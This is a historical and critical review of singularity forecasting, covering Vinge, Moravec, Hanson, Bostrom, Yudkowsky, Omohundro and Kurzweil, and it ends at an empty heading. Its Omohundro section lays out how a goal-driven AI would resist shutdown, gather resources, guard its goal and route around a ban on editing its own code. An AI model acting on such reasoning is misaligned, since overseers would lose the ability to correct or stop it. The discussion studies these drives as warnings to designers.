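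Vinge recalled that Good had proposed a rule for such situations, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", although he could not find where. He liked the rule, but noted that it was hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

In the best case Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered kindly, but even this troubled him. A mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might eventually have little sympathy for the person it had once been. Strongly superhuman minds might also copy and merge parts of themselves. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and unchanging minds.

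That conclusion fits poorly with Vinge's account of the worst case. He readily judged extinction and mental servitude to be bad, and he expected his audience to agree. His doubts about good and evil apply better to futures in which minds merge and change size.

### Signs of failure, and the forecast for 2005 to 2030

Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity was coming. In 1993 he thought single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case a brain could be ten billion times as powerful as the hardware of the day. Hardware improvements would then level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate the increasingly complex work of making better chips. The result would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

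By 2003 he considered software the stronger reason for doubt. People might have the hardware and never learn to organise it into a mind. His half-joking law for this case, in *Technological Singularity*, was that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If E is the effectiveness of the software, H that of the hardware and k a constant, then

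E = k log H.

Each doubling of H adds the same amount to E. A thousandfold improvement in hardware is about ten doublings, so it improves the software by ten equal steps, and a millionfold improvement adds only twenty. If hardware grew exponentially, software would improve linearly. Machines might still pass humans eventually, as in Sandberg's model, but without runaway improvement.

In a 2007 talk, Vinge described more visible signs that a singularity was not going to happen. Enormous software projects would collapse. Demand for advanced chips would fall because nobody could use them properly, and manufacturers would stop trying to improve them even though improvement was still physically possible. By 2040, ageing enthusiasts in old people's homes would be asking where the singularity was. Vinge still considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

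These symptoms had not appeared by December 2026. Processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat, but manufacturers kept raising total computing power by running more processors in parallel. In 2003 Vinge advised people to watch researchers' progress in applying biological ideas to massively parallel systems. Engineers now train neural networks on very large numbers of parallel processors, which is the kind of progress he thought a singularity would require.

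In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable.

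Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by 2023, but the first version is hard to judge because "means" might refer only to hardware. The second is still open, with four years of his range remaining. AI systems now outperform the best humans at some very demanding intellectual work, but none is known to surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard that Vinge set in 2007.

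Vinge's range was somewhat optimistic given his own premises. He based it largely on the growth of computing power, and reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware matched the brain only towards the end of that period, the machines would arrive after 2030.

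### Moravec's welcome for the machines

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and also spoke at the 1993 symposium, expected much the same events as Vinge and looked forward to them. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) forecast machines equivalent to humans by about 2028.

The physicist Roger Penrose explained the calculation in his 1990 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. Moravec judged that computers could already match the processing of the retina, an extension of the brain. He scaled this up to the whole brain and concluded that robots would need about a million times the computing power that robotics researchers were using. A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, so his forty years allow two years for each. Penrose replied that too little was known about what the parts of the brain do to give the estimate much weight.

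Penrose also disliked the word "equivalence", because a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider's nervous system does would be vastly superior to the spider in other ways, such as arithmetic. He meant this as a criticism, but it gives some support to Vinge's "small leap", since a machine that had only just matched people at their best skills would probably be far ahead of them at many others.

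In extracts from the book on organism.earth, Moravec describes a "genetic takeover", in which human culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human genes once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. He wrote that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". According to M. Mitchell Waldrop's 1989 New York Times review, reproduced in Picciano's *Hans Moravec's Book*, Moravec too expected competition between nations to drive this development. But he thought of the machines as children, and hoped that we would be proud when they called themselves our descendants.

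He also proposed a way for people to join them. A robot surgeon would simulate the brain one layer at a time, let the patient switch back and forth between the tissue and the simulation to check that nothing felt different, and then remove the tissue. Penrose doubted that the check would work, because a patient might well not notice the loss of one small part, and as more of the brain was removed, less of the person would be left to notice anything.

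Waldrop and Penrose both objected that Moravec had taken machine consciousness for granted. The objection matters more to Moravec's argument than to Vinge's, because a machine without any experience could still end the human era but could hardly be an heir in the sense Moravec intended. Penrose believed that computers would never achieve genuine understanding. He pointed out that if they could outperform us without being conscious, a view he associated with the philosopher John Searle, then Moravec's programme would leave the planet under the rule of "insentient robots".

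Moravec also saw the word "singularity" differently because he was ready to join the machines. Vinge told Orban that when he used the word on a panel at Carnegie Mellon in 1982, Moravec agreed with everything except the name. Moravec said that the transition would be unintelligible only to people who stayed behind, and that he intended "to ride that curve".

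## The dispute over whether humans can understand smarter minds (1998 to 2008)

Several of Vinge's readers doubted that even the people Moravec expected to be left behind would be completely unable to understand smarter minds. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes how Robin Hanson, who later became an economics professor, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the singularity. He felt that conversations about the idea wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. Thirteen people commented, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology.

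The sceptics Vinge had talked to earlier mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. The 1998 commentators were more willing to accept that such a machine could be built. Some thought Vinge exaggerated how fast change would follow, including the philosopher Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". But Vinge observed in his reply that the commentators most often criticised his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

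### Goldfish, insects and chimpanzees

Vinge supported that claim by comparing the gap between posthumans and humans to the gap between humans and goldfish. No explanation could make a goldfish understand a mortgage, and Vinge suspected that humans would likewise be unable to understand posthuman affairs.

Yet even goldfish can predict a little about people. They learn to gather at the surface when somebody comes with food, without knowing why people keep pets. Humans would also have two advantages that goldfish lack. They would build the first superhuman machines, or at least the machines that built them, and a machine that can talk could try to explain itself to people.

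The programmer Hal Finney made a similar point on the email list, using insects as his example. Insects may understand nothing in our sense of the word, but their behaviour reflects a working model of a world that includes humans. A butterfly flies away from large animals. This is a good response to people, since some would try to catch it, and the butterfly doesn't need to know what a collector is. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans. Finney concluded that we could expect to predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

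Insects acquired these responses over many generations of natural selection, which killed the ones that responded badly. People would have no such history with superhuman machines. Insects also fail to foresee some human actions that matter enormously to them, such as a builder paving over an ant nest. So a less intelligent creature may predict much of what affects it and still miss the event that kills it.

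Hanson wrote that people usually kill ants because we cannot bargain with them. If we could offer ants a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a chalked area, we would love to have them around. Programmers keep and reuse software that is often much stupider than ants because they can tell it what to do. Hanson thought people were flexible enough to take instructions from much cleverer beings. If posthumans found us useless, it would more likely be because we could not do the work, or because a competitor did it more cheaply. This is not reassuring, but it does show that, just as a courier can deliver a contract without being able to read it, people might work for minds they did not understand.

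Another member of the list, Kessell-Haak (1998), preferred a comparison with chimpanzees, which have fairly complex social behaviour and a simple sense of self. A chimpanzee can learn far more about its keeper than a goldfish can, so the answer depends largely on which animal we choose, and the analogy gives no basis for choosing. Yudkowsky complained on the list that "battling analogies" could never resolve the dispute, and wanted people to argue about how a specific AI would work.

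### Hanson's threshold

Vinge's comparison seems to rank creatures on a scale, where none can understand those well above it. Hanson challenged this picture in his comment for the symposium. He thought the most important step on the scale was the ability to use general language and think abstractly. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Goldfish do not understand us because they have no abstract understanding of anything. Humans already have this ability, so how well we could understand another mind would depend mainly on how much we knew about minds. Understanding the best new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but Hanson saw little reason to think that people could not develop these or learn them from someone else.

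The commentator Damien Sullivan reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computing. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, and a person with pencil and paper seems able to do the same. Sullivan therefore expected the gap between humans and superhuman minds to resemble that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, about four thousand times as much. He compared a difference in kind to the difference between any computer and a wristwatch, and saw no evidence of anything that far above us.

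"Given enough time and memory" is a demanding condition. At one step per second, a person would need about 32 million years to carry out the quadrillion program steps that a single advanced AI chip can now perform in about a second. Even someone who finished might not know what the program was for, just as a reader can check every line of a long proof without seeing why the theorem is true. Sullivan allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, in which case people could not grasp them, whether or not smarter minds differed from human ones in kind.

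Hanson replied to worries about human memory by arguing that groups already understand things no individual does and manage systems too complex for any one person. This works when people can divide a subject into parts, but Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, suggested a case in which it might not. Six billion people who together know a trillion words could be worse off than a machine that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter. Adding people would add words, but perhaps none of them would notice that the words are made of letters.

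That example also supports Hanson's argument, because children learn about letters easily once someone shows them. People may be able to learn concepts they could never have discovered. His argument makes it likely that humans could understand something about almost any mind if someone explained it to them honestly, but it does not show how much they could understand.

### Steering towards a future

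Bostrom objected to including unpredictability in the definition of the singularity. He argued that if people could know nothing about the world afterward, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not predict the effects of their actions.

This suggests that few people fully believe the claim, though it doesn't prove the claim false, since the future might be beyond anyone's influence. Anyone who would prefer careful engineers to build the first superintelligence thinks that care makes a good outcome more likely. Vinge had a similar preference, hoping for a slow transition because he thought it would be safer.

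Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent agents competed, economic theory should predict parts of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that even a dominant machine almost certainly could not send signals faster than light, and that it could not build a device that copies an unknown quantum state. Nielsen also pointed out that a forecast can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability of winning.

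Physics and economics leave open what a superintelligence would use its power for. Bostrom's answer was the "track hypothesis", which he built up roughly as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values.
2. Greater intelligence will not make it abandon its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will let it reshape the world to suit those values.
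4. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people will hold at the time.

Each plausible value has an end state, which Bostrom called an "attractor", in which the world contains as much of that value as possible. He compared the routes to these end states with tracks, because once events were on one, they would continue to the end. If the winning value were pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually arrange all the matter it could reach into whatever structure produced the most pleasure.

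Bostrom did not think this would make everything clear. People might be unable to work out which structure produces the most pleasure, or have no idea how that pleasure would feel. He accepted that in this last sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

Under the track hypothesis, predicting the distant future depends on knowing what the builders will value and whether they will manage to put those values into the machine. Bostrom treated failure as an exception that would take a serious mistake. The hypothesis also assumes that one value prevails completely and that the people who hold it want as much of it as possible. If several groups shared power, or if the builders wanted a moderate amount of many different things, there might be no single end state to predict.

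Yudkowsky doubted that the builders' values would decide the matter. In his comment for the symposium, he argued that if moral questions have true answers, superintelligent beings would be better than people at finding and acting on them. He conceded that if morality were arbitrary, his enthusiasm for the singularity could be "suicidally wrong".

On the email list, Yudkowsky reduced the prospects for humans to three questions about a superintelligence's motives: whether it would still care about efficiency and need atoms, whether it would consider humans valuable, and, if it did, whether it would upgrade them by force. If it needed the atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". If it valued them and did not force them to change, they could live on as they were until they outgrew that life. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions. His scheme links each set of motives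 to an outcome, but someone who does not know the motives cannot use it to make a forecast.

Sandberg was concerned about how the unknowability claim affected discussion. In a passage that the writer Damien Broderick quoted in his comment, Sandberg warned that people used the claim to end all further inquiry, as religious believers do with "It is the Will of God". He thought it also encouraged helplessness. Hanson repeated the warning and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others to stop analysing the post-singularity world.

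Sandberg's warning is a good reason to demand strong evidence before accepting this claim, because people who accept it may stop looking for evidence against it. The warning is not evidence that the claim is false, since a true claim can also be discouraging.

### What Vinge gave up

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's threshold. He restated his idea in a mild form, saying that superhuman intelligence appeared plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this mild form was still very credible. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's more and more plausible.

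In the more moderate picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being. The rest of the mind would correlate vast amounts of information outside its awareness and pass the results to the self-aware part as extraordinarily good intuitions. A person might be able to talk to such a mind almost as an equal. But if asked how it knew something, it might have no better answer than people have when asked how they recognise a face.

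Vinge attached an essay he had written in 1996 as one "possible flavor of unknowability". It describes a worldwide network of minds that merge, separate and share what they know. He compared the network to bacteria, which exchange genes across very different types, so that even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. He also compared it to business corporations, which can grow, shrink or disappear while their knowledge survives elsewhere. Readers can follow this quite well, which counts against the strong form of his claim, although they cannot easily imagine being one of those minds.

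On the email list, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson found the milder phrase hard to object to, but he questioned the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very difficult to envision over a billion years, whereas Vinge thought this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson understood Vinge to be arguing that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years even though human brains ran no faster.

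Little of the original claim survived. In its strong form, the claim is that humans can know nothing about the world after the singularity, so a single well-supported forecast refutes it. The mild form is compatible with almost any forecast, including Bostrom's expanding sphere and Nielsen's physical limits.

Whether the mild form is interesting depends on what "qualitatively" means. Many past advances are too complicated for one person to understand. Sullivan mentioned hearing that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, but its engineers can explain any part of it by consulting one another. Superhuman progress would be different in kind if no group of people could explain it this way, even with help from the machines. Vinge thought it would be different in kind and Hanson thought it probably wouldn't, but neither had evidence that could convince the other.

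Vinge did not always use the milder wording. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarises Vinge's 2007 talk as predicting a transformation so profound that what follows it is "unknowable", but Orban recalls Vinge saying in 2008 that the future could become hard for us to understand.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes more precisely than before what people can and cannot know about a smarter mind. He imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he can only guess the best move he can find, and he would make the same guess for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better amounts to expecting the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. This belief has real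 content because a draw or a loss would count against it.

Chess ratings put numbers on such beliefs. In the widely used Elo system, if one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 400 points, this gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games the stronger player should score about 91 points, perhaps with 91 wins and 9 losses, or with 82 wins and 18 draws. For a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99.

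The weaker player can do this calculation before the game, but she can't name the moves that will beat her. If she always could, she could play them herself and would be as strong as her opponent. If she has an even chance of guessing each of her opponent's forty moves, her chance of guessing all forty is about one in a trillion, even though she can be fairly confident of losing.

Yampolskiy (2019) presents a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. They can still predict some actions, just as a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal.

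Surprising moves are not in themselves a sign of intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also hard to predict, yet you can be fairly confident of beating one. In a thought experiment from the post, Yudkowsky assigns a probability to each move that Kasparov might make, and a computer picks a move at random according to those probabilities. He can predict the computer's moves no better than he can predict Kasparov's, but the computer will be a much weaker player because it will sometimes play dreadful moves that Kasparov would avoid.

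A forecaster therefore needs some evidence of ability. Chess ratings provide it by summarising a player's past games, but a superintelligence that nobody has yet built has no past performance to summarise.

Above all, the forecaster needs to know the agent's goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, wherever in the city they start. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads. If the friend secretly meant to take him to a warehouse, the first few turns might look the same, and his prediction would be wrong.

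*Chess and Informatics* records that the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Its engineers could not have matched its play, but they knew what it would use its ability for, because they had programmed it to win, which is the goal set by the rules of chess. Bostrom's track hypothesis relies on the same kind of knowledge, since it predicts the end state of the world from the winning value.

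One reader saw nothing mysterious in this. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches it on and off to keep the room at 20°C. This way of predicting works for simple devices as well as intelligent ones, but it can fail, for example when the weather is too cold for the heater to keep the room warm.

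Predictions of this kind are also very coarse. "Kasparov wins" is true of an enormous number of final positions, and "we reach the airport" would be true even if the driver ran every red light on the way. People might know that a superintelligence would achieve its goal without knowing what else it would change. An unfamiliar method could have side effects that nobody had thought to ask about, and those might matter more to people than the goal.

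### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to predict an AI system's behavior without knowing its particular goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro presented the argument in March 2008 at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis, using the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. More space, time, energy and matter would help it pursue this goal or almost any other, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. It also has a reason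 to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence.

The robot could have reason to resist a shutdown even if it did not fear death or dislike people, and even if it would probably fail. Suppose it values only the number of games it wins, and expects to win 10,000 more if it keeps running. A 1 per cent chance of preventing a shutdown is then worth 100 games, so an attempt is worthwhile even if it means giving up 50 games.

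Omohundro expected such a system to protect its goal as well. A machine that loves books, for example, has a reason to resist being persuaded to burn them, because it would then work against its original goal. He allowed some exceptions, including one he credited to Carl Shulman. A machine in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goals, even revenge that would harm the machine itself, and let its opponent see this because it could deter an attack.

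Omohundro also expected self-improving machines to become more consistent in their choices. Someone in Memphis who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay a dollar for each move to a preferred city and end up back in Memphis, three dollars poorer. A theorem in economics shows that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number based on how desirable it is. Omohundro thought a machine able to examine itself would look for such inconsistencies and remove them if doing so did not take too many resources.

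One question Yudkowsky had left open in 1998 was whether a superintelligence would still need atoms. Omohundro's argument implies that it would try to acquire them for nearly any goal. This prediction requires less information than a prediction of the final result, but it only gives people a reason to expect the machine to gather resources, and doesn't tell them what it will eventually do with them.

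The main objection is that Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system assumed most of what his argument needed. His reasoning applies to a machine that judges all its actions by their effect on an open-ended goal. If the robot's goal were only to win one game by Friday, it would have little reason to resist a shutdown after winning. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives more unusual exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A machine might also be very capable without organising everything it does around one goal. People have goals too, but very few people behave like the "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" that Omohundro expected the robot to resemble.

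The theorem about utility functions doesn't remove this difficulty, because it requires consistent choices but places no limit on what the agent finds desirable. A machine that always lets people switch it off can be consistent if its utility function gives a high value to obeying that request. Omohundro's qualification, "unless explicitly counteracted", leaves room for such a design. But he doubted that designers could counteract the drive to self-improvement, because a powerful machine would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If designers forbade it to edit its own code, it might build another program to do the forbidden work.

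Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh classify Omohundro's case as based on philosophical argument and expert judgement in *AI prediction case study 5*. In 2008 no machine was advanced enough to test it. The case is still persuasive as a warning to designers, because someone who gives a powerful machine an open-ended goal without planning for these side effects should expect it to have reasons to stay on and acquire more resources. Whether it holds as a forecast about all advanced machines depends on what kinds of goals engineers give them.

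### Which sense of "intelligible" the debate settled

The debate settled only part of one question, whether humans can predict what a smarter mind will do. People who know its goal and have evidence of its ability can often predict the result, but they cannot reliably predict its individual actions. Neither the symposium nor the later essays answered whether anyone will have that knowledge about a superintelligence.

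Whether people could explain smarter minds remained unsettled. Hanson had the better argument, and later used familiar economics to describe a whole society of emulations, but he had no example of people learning to understand a mind far beyond their own. Bostrom and Vinge doubted that people could imagine what being posthuman would feel like. Hardly anyone asked directly whether people could judge a posthuman future to be good or bad, although Yudkowsky assumed his readers would see "we're dead" as a bad outcome.

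## Why AGI became the expected cause (1999 to 2019)

In the late 1990s, people who expected a singularity disagreed about what would cause it. Vinge had named four routes to superhuman intelligence, and he thought improving people with computers would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch. Twenty years later, most writers on the subject assumed AGI would be the cause. Two reasons for the change were an argument about what software can do that brains cannot, and the success of machine learning, in which a program improves by training on data or by practice instead of following rules people wrote.

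### Three schools of thought

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" so loosely that Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted its uses into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its strong form, it claims that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

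Vinge's event horizon school holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong form claims that nobody can predict anything about that future.

The third school, the intelligence explosion, was the one Good and Yudkowsky held. Its premise is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, the first leads to only ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1 others, the fiftieth round after the first contains about 117 improvements, and the rounds keep growing. Yudkowsky's essay gives no measurement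 of how many further improvements each one triggers.

AGI plays a different part in each school. For Kurzweil, it is a milestone that accelerating technological progress will reach. Vinge's version requires a superhuman mind, whatever it is made of. An intelligence explosion requires a mind that can improve minds, but that mind need not be artificial. Yudkowsky's first example was people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. The case for AGI in particular therefore had to come from elsewhere.

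### Kurzweil's law and his dates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that every evolutionary process, whether it produces species or machines, speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies better methods for creating the next. He added that success attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. In his account, each technology eventually reaches its limits, and engineers then switch to another. He counted five such technologies in computing since the 1890 US census, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to keep computing power per dollar growing.

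Sandberg sets out the mathematics. Let W be the world's knowledge. More knowledge means faster technical progress, which adds to knowledge, so W grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds computing resources, N, which grow exponentially on their own schedule. If N = e^(kt), where k is their growth rate and c is a constant, then

dW/dt = cNW, which gives W(t) = W₀ exp[(c/k)(e^(kt) − 1)].

This "double exponential" grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. Sandberg asks why N should grow independently of W, since greater knowledge would presumably make computing cheaper too. If N rose in proportion to W, the equation would become dW/dt = cW², which has the same form as the 1960 population equation, and W would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out growth that fast because he thought infinite knowledge too unlikely, so his singularity is a period of very rapid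 but finite growth.

He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives roughly that figure, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000. A bigger problem is that nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress" across all technology, so nobody can check whether the rate has doubled.

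Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer to have it by 2020. Software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, computers would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges could not tell them from people. He usually gives 2029 for AGI and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that at the singularity people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold by merging" with their machines.

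Kurzweil therefore expects AGI sixteen years before the singularity, and he expects humans to join the machines instead of losing to them. He considers the merged civilisation still human. Sarosiek (2025) objects in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* that Kurzweil's confidence in both dates has become an article of faith, and that Kurzweil says too little about who would control the technology linking minds to machines.

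Kurzweil has not moved either date. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he said that most people now expected a machine to pass the Turing test sooner than he did. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in July 2026 and said "We are now, like, in the singularity". Fortune used "singularity" to mean AI that surpasses humans. What Kurzweil predicts for 2045 is much more demanding, so both men could be right.

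### Who chose the milestones?

Kurzweil's most famous evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from two billion years near the beginning to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

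In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether such trends could predict anything or were just lines drawn through arbitrarily chosen milestones. The worry is serious because people remember many recent events and few ancient ones. Someone who picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago will find gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years. These gaps form a straight line on a chart like Kurzweil's, even if history has moved at a steady pace.

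Kurzweil replied that the line did not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his curve, but it is a much weaker answer to the memory problem. The compilers were all modern people looking back from about the same date, so combining their lists averages out their individual quirks but does not remove the bias they share.

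The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the data for his own research, criticized it more harshly than most critics did. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admits that only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment a biology professor posted online for a class. Modis suggests that fading memory could explain the whole pattern.

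The journalist Kevin Drum raised another objection in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of the present, and wrote that the singularity "should be right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". The writer Kevin Kelly generalised the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity arriving then.

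In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that one cannot validly extend a line on a chart with logarithmic time. He is right, because each equal step along that axis cuts the time before the present to a tenth, so the line never reaches today, let alone 2045. The chart therefore cannot supply a date, and his dates have to rest on trends in computing. At most the chart shows that milestones have come closer together, and the memory problem puts even that in doubt.

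Modis also thought Kurzweil was wrong to use an exponential curve. He argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens out at a ceiling. The two curves differ by less than 15 per cent until growth reaches about 13 per cent of the ceiling, so it is hard to tell from past data which one is right. But their forecasts differ widely. When Modis fitted both curves to his milestones, the exponential predicted the next one in 2009, another in 2015, and one every six days by 2022, while the S-curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078.

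Milestones have come nowhere near as often as every six days, but Kurzweil had not forecast that they would. Forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. Modis expected internet use in the United States to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) puts it at about 92 per cent and still rising.

Kurzweil has a better argument for AGI than the milestones. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper, but computers now work out many details of the next generation's design. He expects progress to keep accelerating when technology "takes full control of its own progression". This is Good's loop, and it does not depend on the dates of past inventions.

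### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who had disputed Vinge's unknowability claim in 1998, also looked for a pattern in the distant past, but he found distinct stages of growth rather than Kurzweil's smooth curve. According to Sandberg, Hanson fitted estimates of world production over two million years with three modes of exponential growth, which matched the estimates better than a hyperbola did. Production doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode.

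In this account, growth is roughly constant within each mode and jumps when a new technology changes the structure of the economy. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought it might come this century, if each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings.

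Two jumps are very little evidence for a forecast. The 6.3-year doubling time is also doubtful for the present, because it implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, while the world economy has recently grown at about 3.5 per cent and doubled in about twenty years. If the current doubling time is twenty years, the last jump was only 45-fold, and another like it would give a doubling time of about five months, which is still extremely fast but much slower than nine days.

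The growth figures also do not show what would start the next mode. Hanson's candidate was cheap machine labour, which he analysed in a separate model. At first, computers make human workers more productive and raise demand for skilled people, while machines that could replace those people are too expensive to be worth buying. As the price of these machines falls, employers begin to buy them, and human wages then fall with it. The economy doubles in months instead of years, largely because factories can make machine workers on demand, while people take years to grow up. Sandberg notes that the model produces this result without assuming that the faster economy speeds up technical progress. If it did, the transition would be even faster.

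Hanson's machines do not have to be smarter than people. He also argued, in a reply to two AI researchers reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, that faster change always widens the gap in values between older and younger generations, and that it makes little difference whether the descendants are "machines or biological meat". One response to the reprint was that emulations would start with human values, while someone has to put values into an AGI. If so, whether growth came from emulations or AGI could matter enormously to the people alive at the time, even if the rate of growth were the same.

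### A society of emulations

Hanson thought emulations might supply the cheap labour before anyone designed an AGI. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumed that engineers had learned to make emulations and used ordinary economics to work out what would happen next.

A firm that has an emulation of one excellent programmer can make ten thousand copies. Hanson therefore expected most emulations to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. Because the copies would compete for work, their wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware they run on. A busy emulation might copy itself to do one task, and the copy would end or retire when it had finished. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living and would depend on any investments they had.

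He guessed that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain and that the economy would double every month or so. An emulation would experience that month as about 83 years. Growth that looked extremely fast from the outside would therefore feel slower to emulations than twentieth-century change felt to the people living through it.

All this describes in detail a post-human society that has no superintelligence. The method works because emulations are copied people, who would presumably still respond to wages and competition. It would be less reliable for minds with unknown motives. The book's premise is weaker than its method, because by December 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, while more than a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems.

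### Comparing the routes

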